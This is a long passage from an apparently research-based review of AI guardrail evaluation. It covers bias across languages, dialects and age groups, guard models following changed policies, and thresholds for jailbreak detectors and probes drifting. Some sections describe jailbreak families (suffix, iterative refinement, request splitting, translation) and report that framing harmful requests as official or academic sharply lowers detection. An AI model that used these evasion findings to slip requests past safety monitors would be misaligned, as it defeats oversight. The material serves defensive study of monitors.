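A translated test set works much like a paired experiment, because the language changes while the content stays almost the same, but this depends on accurate translation. Kavumba and colleagues used a language model to translate 1,725 prompts and responses, and a second model judged 71 of the prompts and 111 of the responses to be badly translated. They replaced all but eleven of these with better versions. If they had left the errors in, some guard models might have lost points for missing harm that the translation had removed.

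Even a correct translation may not resemble what people write, because it usually lacks local slang, misspellings and switches between languages. This matters more if the guard model's training data is also translated. Kavumba and colleagues trained a Japanese guard model on data translated in a similar way to their test prompts, and it scored 88.5% on that test, level with the best multilingual model. Translated training data can therefore work for translated prompts, but Japanese users' own messages could be harder.

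Tuzhykov tested the service on both translated and original Ukrainian messages. Of 238 messages translated from English, the service classified 4 correctly only in English and 7 correctly only in Ukrainian, so translation made no clear difference. Its false-positive rate was 0.8% on the translated messages and 4.3% on messages originally written in Ukrainian, but the confidence intervals overlap and the sets weren't equally hard. All seven false positives in the original set were harmless messages that closely resembled a harmful one, and that set had 36 such messages, compared with 12 in the translated set.

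Translated tests also leave out harms specific to a country. Tasawong and colleagues asked native speakers to write safe and harmful prompts about local festivals, landmarks and public figures. The guardrails did about as well on these as on the translated prompts, so unfamiliar names alone weren't a serious problem. A harder set contained requests for content that encourages people to do things they should not do in a particular country. Both sets had English versions, so the effect of local knowledge can be separated from the effect of language.

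In English, Llama Guard 3 caught about half of the harmful requests in the harder set, compared with 79% of those in the general set, with a similar false-positive rate. OpenAI's service caught 9% of the harmful requests in the harder set (31 of 335), compared with 54% in the general set. These figures were also calculated from the published scores. Tasawong and colleagues report an average drop of 36 points in the area under the precision curve, but this exaggerates the problem because the measure falls when harmful prompts are rarer, and they make up only 22% of the harder set, compared with 58% of the general one. The two sets also contain different kinds of requests, so a lack of local knowledge may not explain the whole loss of detection.

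Telling a model to consider local norms helped only if its training had already covered them. The instruction improved a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points on the harder prompts in local languages, but made GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 slightly worse. *SEA-Guard* (2026) similarly found that guard models trained on translated data did poorly on the region's cultural tests.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract rules from AI regulations and official guidelines for 13 language settings, then to write test prompts directly in each language rather than translate them. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% of the simplest harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 34%. These scores cannot be attributed to language alone, because the rules changed with the language and neither model received the local rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which did receive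 them, caught 94%, with a false-positive rate of 27%.

### Dialect

Speakers of a dialect can face the same problems within one language. In 2019, researchers reported that toxicity classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews this and later work, and notes that the dialect can trigger extra flags even when the text never mentions race.

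Most recent measurements are of related systems. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined classifiers that label the emotions in a text. One of them, SpanEmo, had a false-positive rate of 25% on text with few features of African American Vernacular English and 60% on text with many. The study's best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in the dialect, and joy less often. A guardrail that used signs of anger to detect threats or harassment could make the same mistake.

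*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on average for African American Language than for mainstream English. Neither study measured how often a guardrail blocks harmless messages, and no published test of current guard models seems to do so.

Such a test could compare the same messages in both varieties. Speakers of the dialect would have to write or at least revise the messages, because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that text converted automatically from standard English underestimates the effects of real dialect. A small gap on converted text would therefore not show that a guardrail treats both varieties equally.

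### Children, older people and professionals

Age can change both how people write and what is safe for them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reviews a study in which crisis-detection models failed to recognise the exaggerated ways adolescents sometimes express distress. A teenager may write "I'm literally dead" about an embarrassing photo and use much the same words when in real danger. A filter tested on adults could raise an alarm over the photo comment or, if it had learned to ignore such phrases, miss the real danger.

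In other cases the correct verdict depends on the user's age. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists advice that is likely to be safe for younger adults but often dangerous for older ones, such as a change of diet that could interact with their medication. A guardrail that receives only the text has to give the same verdict for a younger user and an older one, so it will be wrong for one of them. It would need the user's age as an input, or the application would need a separate guardrail for each age group.

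*YouthSafe* (2025) describes a general guard model further trained on risks to young people. Its developers warn that such a model could be too sensitive for adults, and they advise against using one standard for both groups. A school therefore can't assume that a filter designed for or validated on one age group will work for both pupils and teachers.

Professionals have the opposite problem to the teenager's, because their ordinary questions contain the words and topics that guardrails look for. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark separate from the PolyGuard model, tested 19 guardrails in eight domains. The guardrails' relative strengths differed between domains but were fairly consistent within each one. LLM Guard, for example, did best on social media. A law firm could infer little from a good result there about how the guardrail would handle legal questions.

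Error rates for the groups most likely to be affected, such as clinicians, biologists and computer-security staff, are hard to find, but Tuzhykov's results give some idea of the risk. The service flagged 10 of 171 (5.8%) harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by only a few edits, but none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. A false-positive rate measured on everyday messages will therefore probably underestimate the rate for pharmacists.

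Professional language can also make guardrails miss more harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues rewrote their harmful prompts as official-sounding enquiries and added harmless enquiries that mention the same subjects. Qwen3Guard 8B's detection rate fell from 44% to 4%, and Llama Guard 3's from 34% to 3%. Both had false-positive rates of 1% or less on the harmless enquiries, but only because they flagged almost nothing. Young found a similar drop in detection when he presented harmful requests as academic research or corporate business. A low false-positive rate for professionals is reassuring only if the guardrail still detects harmful requests written in the same style.

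### Separating the guardrail's errors from disputed labels

A gap between groups may arise because annotators misunderstood one group's language or because the groups have different standards for what is harmful, rather than because the guardrail is at fault. In Tasawong and colleagues' study, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others unsafe. The researchers labelled such cases "sensitive", then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Flagging the same criticism could therefore count as an error in a prompt and a correct detection in a response.

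Biased labels can also hide a performance gap between groups. Suppose that annotators who don't know a dialect wrongly label 100 of 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, and a classifier trained on similar labels flags the same 100. The test counts these as correct detections, so the measured false-positive rate is zero, although the true rate is 10%. More test data labeled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem.

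To separate these explanations, a study needs matching messages in both varieties and annotators from both groups. The annotators should first say what each message means and then whether a written rule prohibits it, without seeing the guardrail's output. The researchers can then calculate the guardrail's error rates separately with each group's labels.

If annotators agree on what the messages mean and whether the rule prohibits them, but the guardrail still makes more errors for one group, the problem is in the guardrail. If they disagree about the meaning, annotators who don't use the dialect have probably misread the messages, and the labels from those who do are better. If they agree on the meaning but not on whether the rule prohibits the messages, the groups have different standards or the rule is unclear. Retraining the guardrail can't settle this, because someone first has to decide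 which standard applies.

Raters disagree with labels often enough that a difference of a few points between two languages could come from the labels. Kavumba and colleagues' raters agreed with the original English labels on 79.5% of the translated prompts they checked. In Zhao and colleagues' check, native speakers agreed with 81.6% of the labels. The gap between Llama Guard 4's false-positive rates in English (9%) and Tamil (45%) is much harder to explain this way, because the prompts are translations of the same originals.

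## Tests in which the policy changes

The correct verdict on the same content can change when the policy changes. A hospital might need medical advice that a public chatbot's policy prohibits, and a platform might allow photographs of cannabis in one country but prohibit them in another.

If two policies disagree about a text, a filter that receives only the text is wrong under one of them. On the same traffic, therefore,

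error under old policy + error under new policy ≥ share of texts on which the policies disagree

Suppose the two policies give different labels to 20% of the assistant's replies, and the filter mislabels 5% of all the replies under the chatbot's policy. Its error under the hospital's policy is then at least 15%. Collecting more of the hospital's replies doesn't help if annotators label them by the chatbot's policy. Training on them might reduce the error under that policy to 1%, but the error under the hospital's policy would then be at least 19%. The hospital has to supply its own policy, either through new labels for retraining or as text in the guardrail's input.

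### Guard models that read the policy

If a guard model's prompt includes the policy, the hospital could in principle delete the rule against medical advice and add its own rule about naming sources without retraining the model.

Llama Guard 3 checks text against all its categories at once, while Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian check one category at a time and output yes or no. The application flags the text if any output is yes. Developers train some newer models on many different policies instead of one list of harms. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 40,000 custom policies, each with simulated conversations that follow it or break it.

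### Whether fine-tuned guard models follow a new policy

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, compared five guard models with the general models from which their developers had fine-tuned them. Each model received the relevant policy in its prompt. The familiar policy used categories from MLCommons, an industry group whose list many guard models follow. The unfamiliar one covered eight risks in financial services, such as disclosing confidential information. The scores are F1, in percent:

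| Guard model | Familiar policy: guard model | Familiar policy: general model | Financial policy: guard model | Financial policy: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73 | 72 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 84 | 82 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

Four of the five guard models did worse on the financial policy than the general models they came from. The smallest Llama Guard was the exception, though Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent.

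Part of the difference comes from how readily the models flag content. The general version of Llama 8B caught 83% of the financial violations and Llama Guard caught 55%, but judging by the published precision figures, the general model also raised about 60% more false alarms. The result for ShieldGemma 9B is clearer. Fine-tuning gave it an advantage under the familiar policy that did not carry over to the financial one. It raised fewer than half as many false alarms as its general counterpart on the familiar policy, but about as many on the financial policy, where it also caught only 63% of violations, compared with 79% for the general model.

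Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small general models on the familiar policy alone and measured how well they could name the violated category. For Llama 3.2 1B, F1 rose from 17% to 80% on the familiar policy and fell from 19% to 2% on the financial one. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. This is stronger evidence of overfitting than the comparison of finished guard models, because only the fine-tuning differed. The models probably relied on the meanings they had learned for each category number during training instead of using the new definitions.

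Guard models can also keep enforcing a rule after someone deletes it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took examples that violated a policy and removed only the violated rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 82% of cases when it reasoned before answering. Under the full policy, the two had detected violations about equally well, with F1 scores of 57% and 55%. Li and colleagues were developing a competing guard model, but the test is simple and the gap is large. If the hospital deleted the rule against medical advice, a guard model like DynaGuard might still block much of that advice.

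Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, while the reasoning model's stayed at about 77%.

### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting by changing the policy during training. Their method, Augmented Policy Training, adds a second copy of each of 24,096 training examples, with the same text but a different policy. It changes the policy in two ways:

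- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the text is unsafe, at least one category that it violates stays in the policy.
- Guideline editing turns a safe example into an unsafe one. A language model extends an existing rule or writes a new category that the text would violate. For instance, a question about whether people may eat any animal is safe under the original policy, but becomes unsafe after the language model adds a category on the treatment of animals.

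The table compares the results on the financial policy. "Detection" means deciding whether a prompt violates the policy, and "category" means naming the violated category. Scores are F1, in percent:

| Training | Llama 1B, detection | Llama 1B, category | Gemma 2B, detection | Gemma 2B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 54 | 19 | 81 | 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71 | 2 | 75 | 1 |
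| Augmented Policy Training | 83 | 39 | 80 | 34 |

The small Llama model scored well above Llama Guard 3 8B, which had an F1 of 65% on the same prompts. For Gemma, however, the method only restored the detection score the model had before fine-tuning. Both models scored 87% on the familiar policy with either kind of training, so the added flexibility did not lower their scores on it.

Llama's gain seems to come from the variety of policies. Training on duplicates of the original examples gave a detection score of 67%, lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Category deletion alone gave 77%, and combining it with guideline editing gave 83%. Guideline editing alone made the model flag everything, because it only turned safe examples into unsafe ones.

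The financial policy was not completely new to the method, since Liu and colleagues had used 800 other examples from the same dataset to guide development. They also tested the Llama model on 900 harmful medical prompts, and it caught 99%. The general model already caught 95%, so the gain was small, and the test included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure false alarms. The trained model was also poor at naming the violated medical category, with an F1 of 14%.

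Neither kind of edit produces an example in which loosening the policy makes a harmful text acceptable. Liu and colleagues left out such examples because a text may violate several rules, which makes it hard to rewrite the policy automatically, though Inan and colleagues included them when training the original Llama Guard. Augmented Policy Training may therefore help more with a rule that the hospital adds than with one it removes.

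### Published policies from eight domains

The *Poly-Guard* benchmark mentioned earlier (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of rules, drawn from social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The benchmark also appears under the names *GUARDSET-X* and *PolyGuard*.

Kang and colleagues used a language model to extract over 1,000 specific rules from more than 150 published policies, including platform rules, guidance from bar associations and the EU AI Act. Other language models, with weaker safety training, then wrote examples that each broke a particular rule, and rewrote them into harmless examples on the same topic. Each label can therefore be traced to a published rule, unlike labels in datasets whose developers invented their own categories.

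The table gives F1 scores in percent for some of the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested. Half the examples are harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score about 67%.

| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71 | 90 | 80 | 64 | 85 | 68 |
| WildGuard | 76 | 87 | 76 | 55 | 80 | 57 |
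| Llama Guard 4 | 62 | 59 | 57 | 39 | 84 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61 | 50 | 44 | 14 | 82 | 37 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Llama Guard 4 did nearly as well as Granite Guardian on cybersecurity but caught only 4% of violations of the EU AI Act. Scores also vary within a single platform's policy. On Instagram's rules, the 19 guardrails averaged an F1 of 72% for hate speech and 27% for identity misrepresentation.

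Newer versions of Llama Guard cover more rules but aren't better at all of them. The average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29% for the first version to 61% for the fourth. On hate speech, however, the third version scored highest, and the fourth scored about 4 points lower.

These results don't show how much of the difference between domains comes from the rules, because the topics and vocabulary change as well. Kang and colleagues note that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

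### The same image under different policies

Testers have to keep the content fixed to measure the effect of the policy alone. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. Each image appears with between seven and eight policies on average, and almost every image is acceptable under some and prohibited under others. For example, a policy for medical education permits nudity that a family platform's policy prohibits.

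To label the images consistently, Song and colleagues had three vision-language models record facts about each one, such as whether it shows a weapon or has a medical context, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A program then applied each policy's rules to these facts, so an image's label changes only when the rules do.

Accuracy and F1 can hide a failure to follow the policy. A model that blocks everything is right about half the time in this benchmark and has an F1 of about 67%. Song and colleagues therefore defined a Policy Shift Score. They group the test cases by image and type of risk, and form every pair in which one policy permits the image and the other prohibits it. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right:

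group score = correct pairs / all such pairs

The Policy Shift Score is the average over all groups. For example, if three policies prohibit an image and two permit it, the group has six pairs. A model that always blocks gets none of them right and scores zero.

Song and colleagues then trained two guard models of their own, both called PolicyShiftGuard. They tested all models on two sets of policies. The first set comes from the same family as the policies used to train PolicyShiftGuard, and the second contains policies held out from its training. Accuracy and Policy Shift Score (PSS) are in percent:

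| Model | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, held-out set | PSS, first set | PSS, held-out set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 52 | 51 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 52 | 52 | 11 | 10 | 3.3 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66 | 58 | 32 | 23 | 0.5 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 69 | 43 | 48 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 78 | 45 | 56 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 87 | 61 | 79 | 51 | 0.1 s |
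| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86 | 70 | 74 | 70 | 0.2 s |

The policy barely affected the output of existing specialised guard models. The large general models did better, but even Gemini got only about half of the pairs right.

PolicyShiftGuard was the most accurate on the first set, but its accuracy fell on the held-out policies, by 16 points for the larger version and 25 for the smaller. The held-out policies don't seem harder, since people scored 88% on the first set and 90% on the held-out set, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini also improved. Song and colleagues rank the models by their average across the two sets, which favours PolicyShiftGuard because it was trained on policies like those in the first. Gemini was more accurate on the held-out policies, although the larger PolicyShiftGuard still got more of the pairs right.

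Song and colleagues trained on matched pairs much like those in the test. Let *s*(block) be the model's score for "unsafe" when the policy prohibits an image, and *s*(pass) its score when another policy permits the same image. The training adds the penalty

max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(pass)])

which disappears once the first score exceeds the second by a margin *m*. Without this penalty, the larger model's average F1 fell from 77% to 59%, even though it trained on the same prompts. Training on a single policy can have much worse results. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model fine-tuned on the most extreme of five policies went on to label every image safe under the other four.

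### Specialised guard models compared with general models

General models follow new policies better in several of these tests, but they can be slow. Li and colleagues measured both accuracy and delay on two policy benchmarks, using the same type of graphics processor:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 69% | 0.2 s |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 71% | 8.4 s |
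| DynaGuard-4B | 70% | 0.2 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 77% | 1.3 s |
| LPG-4B | 85% | 0.7 s |

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B about 35 times slower and only two points more accurate. Li and colleagues' guard model, LPG-4B, replaces most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text. Its lead comes mostly from one benchmark, whose training data it had used. On a third benchmark, which was new to both LPG-4B and DynaGuard-4B, the two guard models had F1 scores of 78% and 77%. GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI, scored 88%.

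A small specialised model can sometimes match a larger general one. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter guard model achieved an F1 of 88.2% on varied written policies, compared with 88.8% for the general model Gemma 4 26B. The guard model also outperformed DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in the same test. It saves time by deciding which policies require reasoning.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that PolicyGuard-4B was about 93% accurate at checking whether web agents had followed policies in domains it was trained on, and 91% accurate in a domain left out of its training. The new domain differed in subject, but the task and the format of the records stayed the same. When UniGuard's developers added policies from one benchmark's training data to the model's own training data, its score on that benchmark rose from 65% to 70%, but its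 scores on two others barely changed.

### Whether writing a new policy is enough

Real policies contain exceptions and conditions. The hospital might prohibit recommending a dose without naming a source, except when the pharmacist has already attached one. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested whether models could apply such policies to 1,000 conversations. Each conversation has three policies:

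- one with about 16 independent rules;
- one with about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions;
- one with about 33 rules in an invented framework with unfamiliar terms.

A model had to name every violated rule and no others. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which it did so:

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
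| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

This measure is strict, because one mistake among 16 rules counts the same as ten. GPT-5.5's published error figures imply that it misjudged about 4% of individual rules at each of the first two levels and roughly 6% to 9% at the third. Its lower score at the second level may therefore come mainly from the larger number of rules. A guardrail that only has to decide whether to block a message would do better than these scores suggest, because it needs to find only one violated rule.

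The number of rules alone doesn't explain the results for gpt-oss-safeguard. When it read the whole policy, its score fell from 38.6% to 2.0% once the policy included exceptions and conditions. When it received one rule at a time, together with the related parts of the policy, it scored 42.3%. It could apply many of the rules but could not work out which ones affected each other. A hospital could therefore get better results by splitting its policy into separate questions and attaching the relevant exceptions to each, but a policy with 29 rules would then need up to 29 calls to the guard model for every message.

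More reasoning also helped mainly with complicated policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference on policies with independent rules. On a more lenient version of the score, the same change added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on those using the invented framework.

Some of the errors were basic misreadings. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a prohibited claim that it had only quoted or had denied. Models also applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed the condition wasn't met. Clearer wording in the policy might prevent some of these mistakes, but its author would have to test the model to find them.

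The benchmark may somewhat favor general models, because language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI wrote it and voted on the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed.

If a guard model can't apply a written policy reliably, an organisation can train a classifier for that policy instead. *BARRED* generates the training examples from a description of the task and a small set of unlabelled texts, and uses a debate between language models to check them. The organisation then doesn't have to run a large reasoning model on every message, but it would have to generate new examples and retrain the classifier whenever the policy changed.

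## Measurements of a threshold carried into a new setting

A guardrail can enforce the right policy and still make far more errors than it did in testing, because its threshold no longer suits the scores it produces. To measure this, researchers choose a threshold that flags a target share, usually 1% or 5%, of one set of harmless items. They then keep that threshold fixed and count how many harmless items it flags after the traffic, the domain or the backbone has changed.

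### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* reports tests of five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the model, such as its activations. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the wording of a prompt is. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions that Fomin also used. They then ran the detectors on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows the share that each detector flagged:

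| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

All but one of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target. The same was true on WildChat, the study's other collection of real conversations.

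Sixteen of the 20 rates are above about 9%, which is as high as chance alone could push the real rate when a threshold is set on only 200 prompts. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat, it flagged fewer real users' prompts than the Dolly threshold did, so the small sample isn't the main problem. Removing WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference.

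Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe comes from an easy mistake, which is to set the threshold on prompts from a dataset the detector has already used. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, and the linear probe was trained on the same 1,600. Because 300 of these came from Dolly, other Dolly prompts received unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. GradSafe and windowed perplexity had no such connection to Dolly, yet they also exceeded the target on all four models.

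### What a detector misses once false alarms are under control

With its original thresholds, MTK had an average detection rate of 96.5% across twelve families of jailbreak on Llama-2, but it also flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When the researchers reset the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell to 57.0%.

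The detection rate also varied widely between families, in a way that AUROC did not predict. These are some of MTK's results on Llama-2 after the reset:

| Jailbreak | How it works | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | adds a suffix to the request | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | another model refines the prompt | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| DrAttack | splits the request into parts | 0.922 | 58.4% |
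| Zulu | translates the request | 0.902 | 3.4% |

SAA and PAIR have almost the same AUROC, but MTK caught nearly seven times as many PAIR prompts. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, as in the earlier model of threshold failures, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a detection rate of about 72%. The SAA prompts instead had very similar scores, most of them just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold raised detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100% and the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. A deployer who relied on either figure alone would badly misjudge the detector's security.

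The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, so the researchers also combined the attack with 850 different requests. Without the attack's suffix, MTK caught 93.5% of these requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. With the suffix, which nobody had designed to evade MTK, it caught 11.2% and 0.7%.

At a stricter target of 1% false positives, the best of the four internal detectors, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average. Its AUROC was 0.938. MTK on the same model had a higher AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore have picked the one that caught less than half as many attacks.

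MTK's results also depended heavily on its reference prompts. When the researchers drew different prompts for Mistral and changed nothing else, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. A detection rate published for one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another, even with the same detector code and main model.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

ToxicChat and WildChat contain many kinds of requests, most of them unrelated to dangerous subjects. A better test for professionals who work with such subjects every day uses harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

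*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested activation probes on matched pairs of this type. The two requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

Schwarz trained a probe on each of five language models, using 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. He then set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests and left it unchanged. The table gives results for 70 pairs and for XSTest, a standard set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original AUROC measures how well the probe separates openly harmful requests from the XSTest prompts.

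| Backbone | Original AUROC | AUROC, pairs | Detection, pairs | False positives, pairs | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

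The Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the pairs. A developer who tested these probes on XSTest would conclude that they almost never block harmless requests.

Moving the threshold would not solve this problem, because the ranking had deteriorated too. When Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the labelled pairs, the two error rates on the remaining pairs still averaged between 23% and 33%. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one 83% to 93% of the time. But harmless requests on one topic often scored higher than harmful requests on another, so no single threshold worked well for all topics.

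Schwarz also trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks on the same activations, with the same rule for setting the threshold. These classifiers made the opposite error, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests in the pairs while flagging at most 21% of the harmless ones. Two classifiers that used only word or letter patterns wrongly flagged 66% and 80% of the harmless requests, so the problem isn't unique to activation probes.

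The broad training data is a more likely cause. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on activations from some of the pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the others, so the activations contained enough information to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Language models wrote the pairs, and real requests from professionals may be easier or harder to tell apart. The labels seem fairly reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94% of them.

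Guard models that read text can have equally unstable false-positive rates. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran several at their default thresholds on three sets of harmless prompts:

| Guard model | Ordinary instructions | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1% | 5.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 3.2% | 19.3% |

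OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. WildGuard flagged three in four of them, but only about one in 80 of the prompts in XSTest, which was also designed to provoke false alarms. A vendor could truthfully advertise either rate for the same guard model and threshold, so a false-positive rate means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

### New tasks and new domains

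Harmless tasks can push scores past a threshold even when they contain no dangerous vocabulary. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studied DonkeyRail, a guardrail that compares an e-mail agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved. A close resemblance may mean that an injected instruction is copying itself from one agent to the next, or that the user asked for a quotation.

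Xiao set the guardrail's threshold using 192 legitimate replies, aiming for a false-positive rate below 2%, and the guardrail flagged none of them. Xiao then tested it on another 192 legitimate replies, based on new request templates and records in new formats. The guardrail flagged 15 of these (7.8%) when the agent ran on GPT-6 Luna and 69 (35.9%) when the agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. In an earlier experiment, where the tasks for setting and testing the threshold shared templates, the guardrail flagged none of the test replies. Because the templates and record formats changed together, the results do not show how much each contributed to the false positives.

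The difference between the two agents may come from how well they did their tasks. Half the test tasks asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template. Sol completed 93 of these 96 tasks and Luna completed 30, and a complete quotation resembles its source. Upgrading the agent could therefore increase false alarms because the new agent follows instructions more faithfully.

At the stricter threshold, DonkeyRail also caught only one of the 19 replies that passed an injected instruction on to two further agents, down from 11 at the default threshold. Its AUROC for separating those 19 replies from legitimate ones was 0.64, so no threshold could have caught nearly all of them while letting nearly all legitimate replies through. Its AUROC on the original test data had been 0.998, but replies in that data were labelled infected if they contained a particular phrase, whether or not they affected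 another agent.

Sadhu and colleagues studied changes of domain using descriptions of cases that comply with or violate regulations in 20 areas, including data protection, healthcare and finance. Their own probe's weight vector points from the average activation of violating texts to that of compliant ones. With a threshold set for each domain, the probe could catch 95% of violations while wrongly flagging 16% of compliant cases. They report that this false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94% when they used one threshold across domains.

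They conclude that the direction of the weight vector carries over to a new domain but the threshold doesn't. The claim about direction needs some qualification. Across eleven datasets, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.85 when it was trained on the dataset it was tested on to 0.73 when it was trained on the others, and a classifier based on word counts did equally well on the unfamiliar datasets. When the probe was trained only on general safety data, its AUROC on questions about finance and law was about 0.3, which is worse than chance and means that it tended to rank violations as safer than compliant texts.

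The text-reading guard models had a clearer threshold problem in these domains. Qwen3Guard usually scored violations above compliant cases (AUROC 0.91), but at its default threshold it caught only about 8% of violations. Setting a new threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 from 16% to 77% and WildGuard's from 12% to 69%.

Ranking these cases may have been easier than ranking cases in practice. A simple word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 on them, so the words in a case often indicated whether it was a violation. Deleting or replacing the relevant rule also did not change the guard models' accuracy. The new thresholds therefore made the models better at flagging cases that sound like violations, but did not make them apply the regulations.

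### A new backbone with the same prompts

A new backbone can shift a probe's scores even if users send the same prompts as before. In the frozen-probe experiments mentioned earlier, Shire and Kim used 16 pairs of public models, each consisting of a model and an update of it. They set each threshold for 1% false positives on the older model. They tested two of the pairs on two datasets and the rest on one, which gave 18 comparisons.

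The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table shows some of these results. A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
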